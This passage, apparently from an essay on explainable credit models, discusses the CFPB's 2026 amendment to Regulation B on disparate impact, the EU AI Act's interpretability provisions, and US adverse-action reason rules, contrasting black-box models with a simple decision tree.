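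The bureau has since amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns reasons for refusal. One affects subgroups, because the rule now states that the act does not cover disparate impact, where a policy harms a protected group without intent to discriminate. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A lender may therefore face no pressure from this regulator to check whether its tree fails a particular group.

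None of these rules explicitly requires a readable model. Recital 72 of the AI Act comes closest, saying that users should be able to understand how a high-risk system works. But recitals are not binding by themselves, and Article 13 requires only that users can interpret the output. A lender with a black box could probably comply by adding a good explanation method, though no court has yet applied Article 13 because the duty hasn't begun.

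American law also requires lenders to give reasons, but not to use a particular kind of model. A lender using a black box has to show that the reasons it gives actually determined the decision, and post-hoc explanations can get these reasons wrong. The one-question tree refuses applicants only for a missed payment in the last year, which they can check against their own records.
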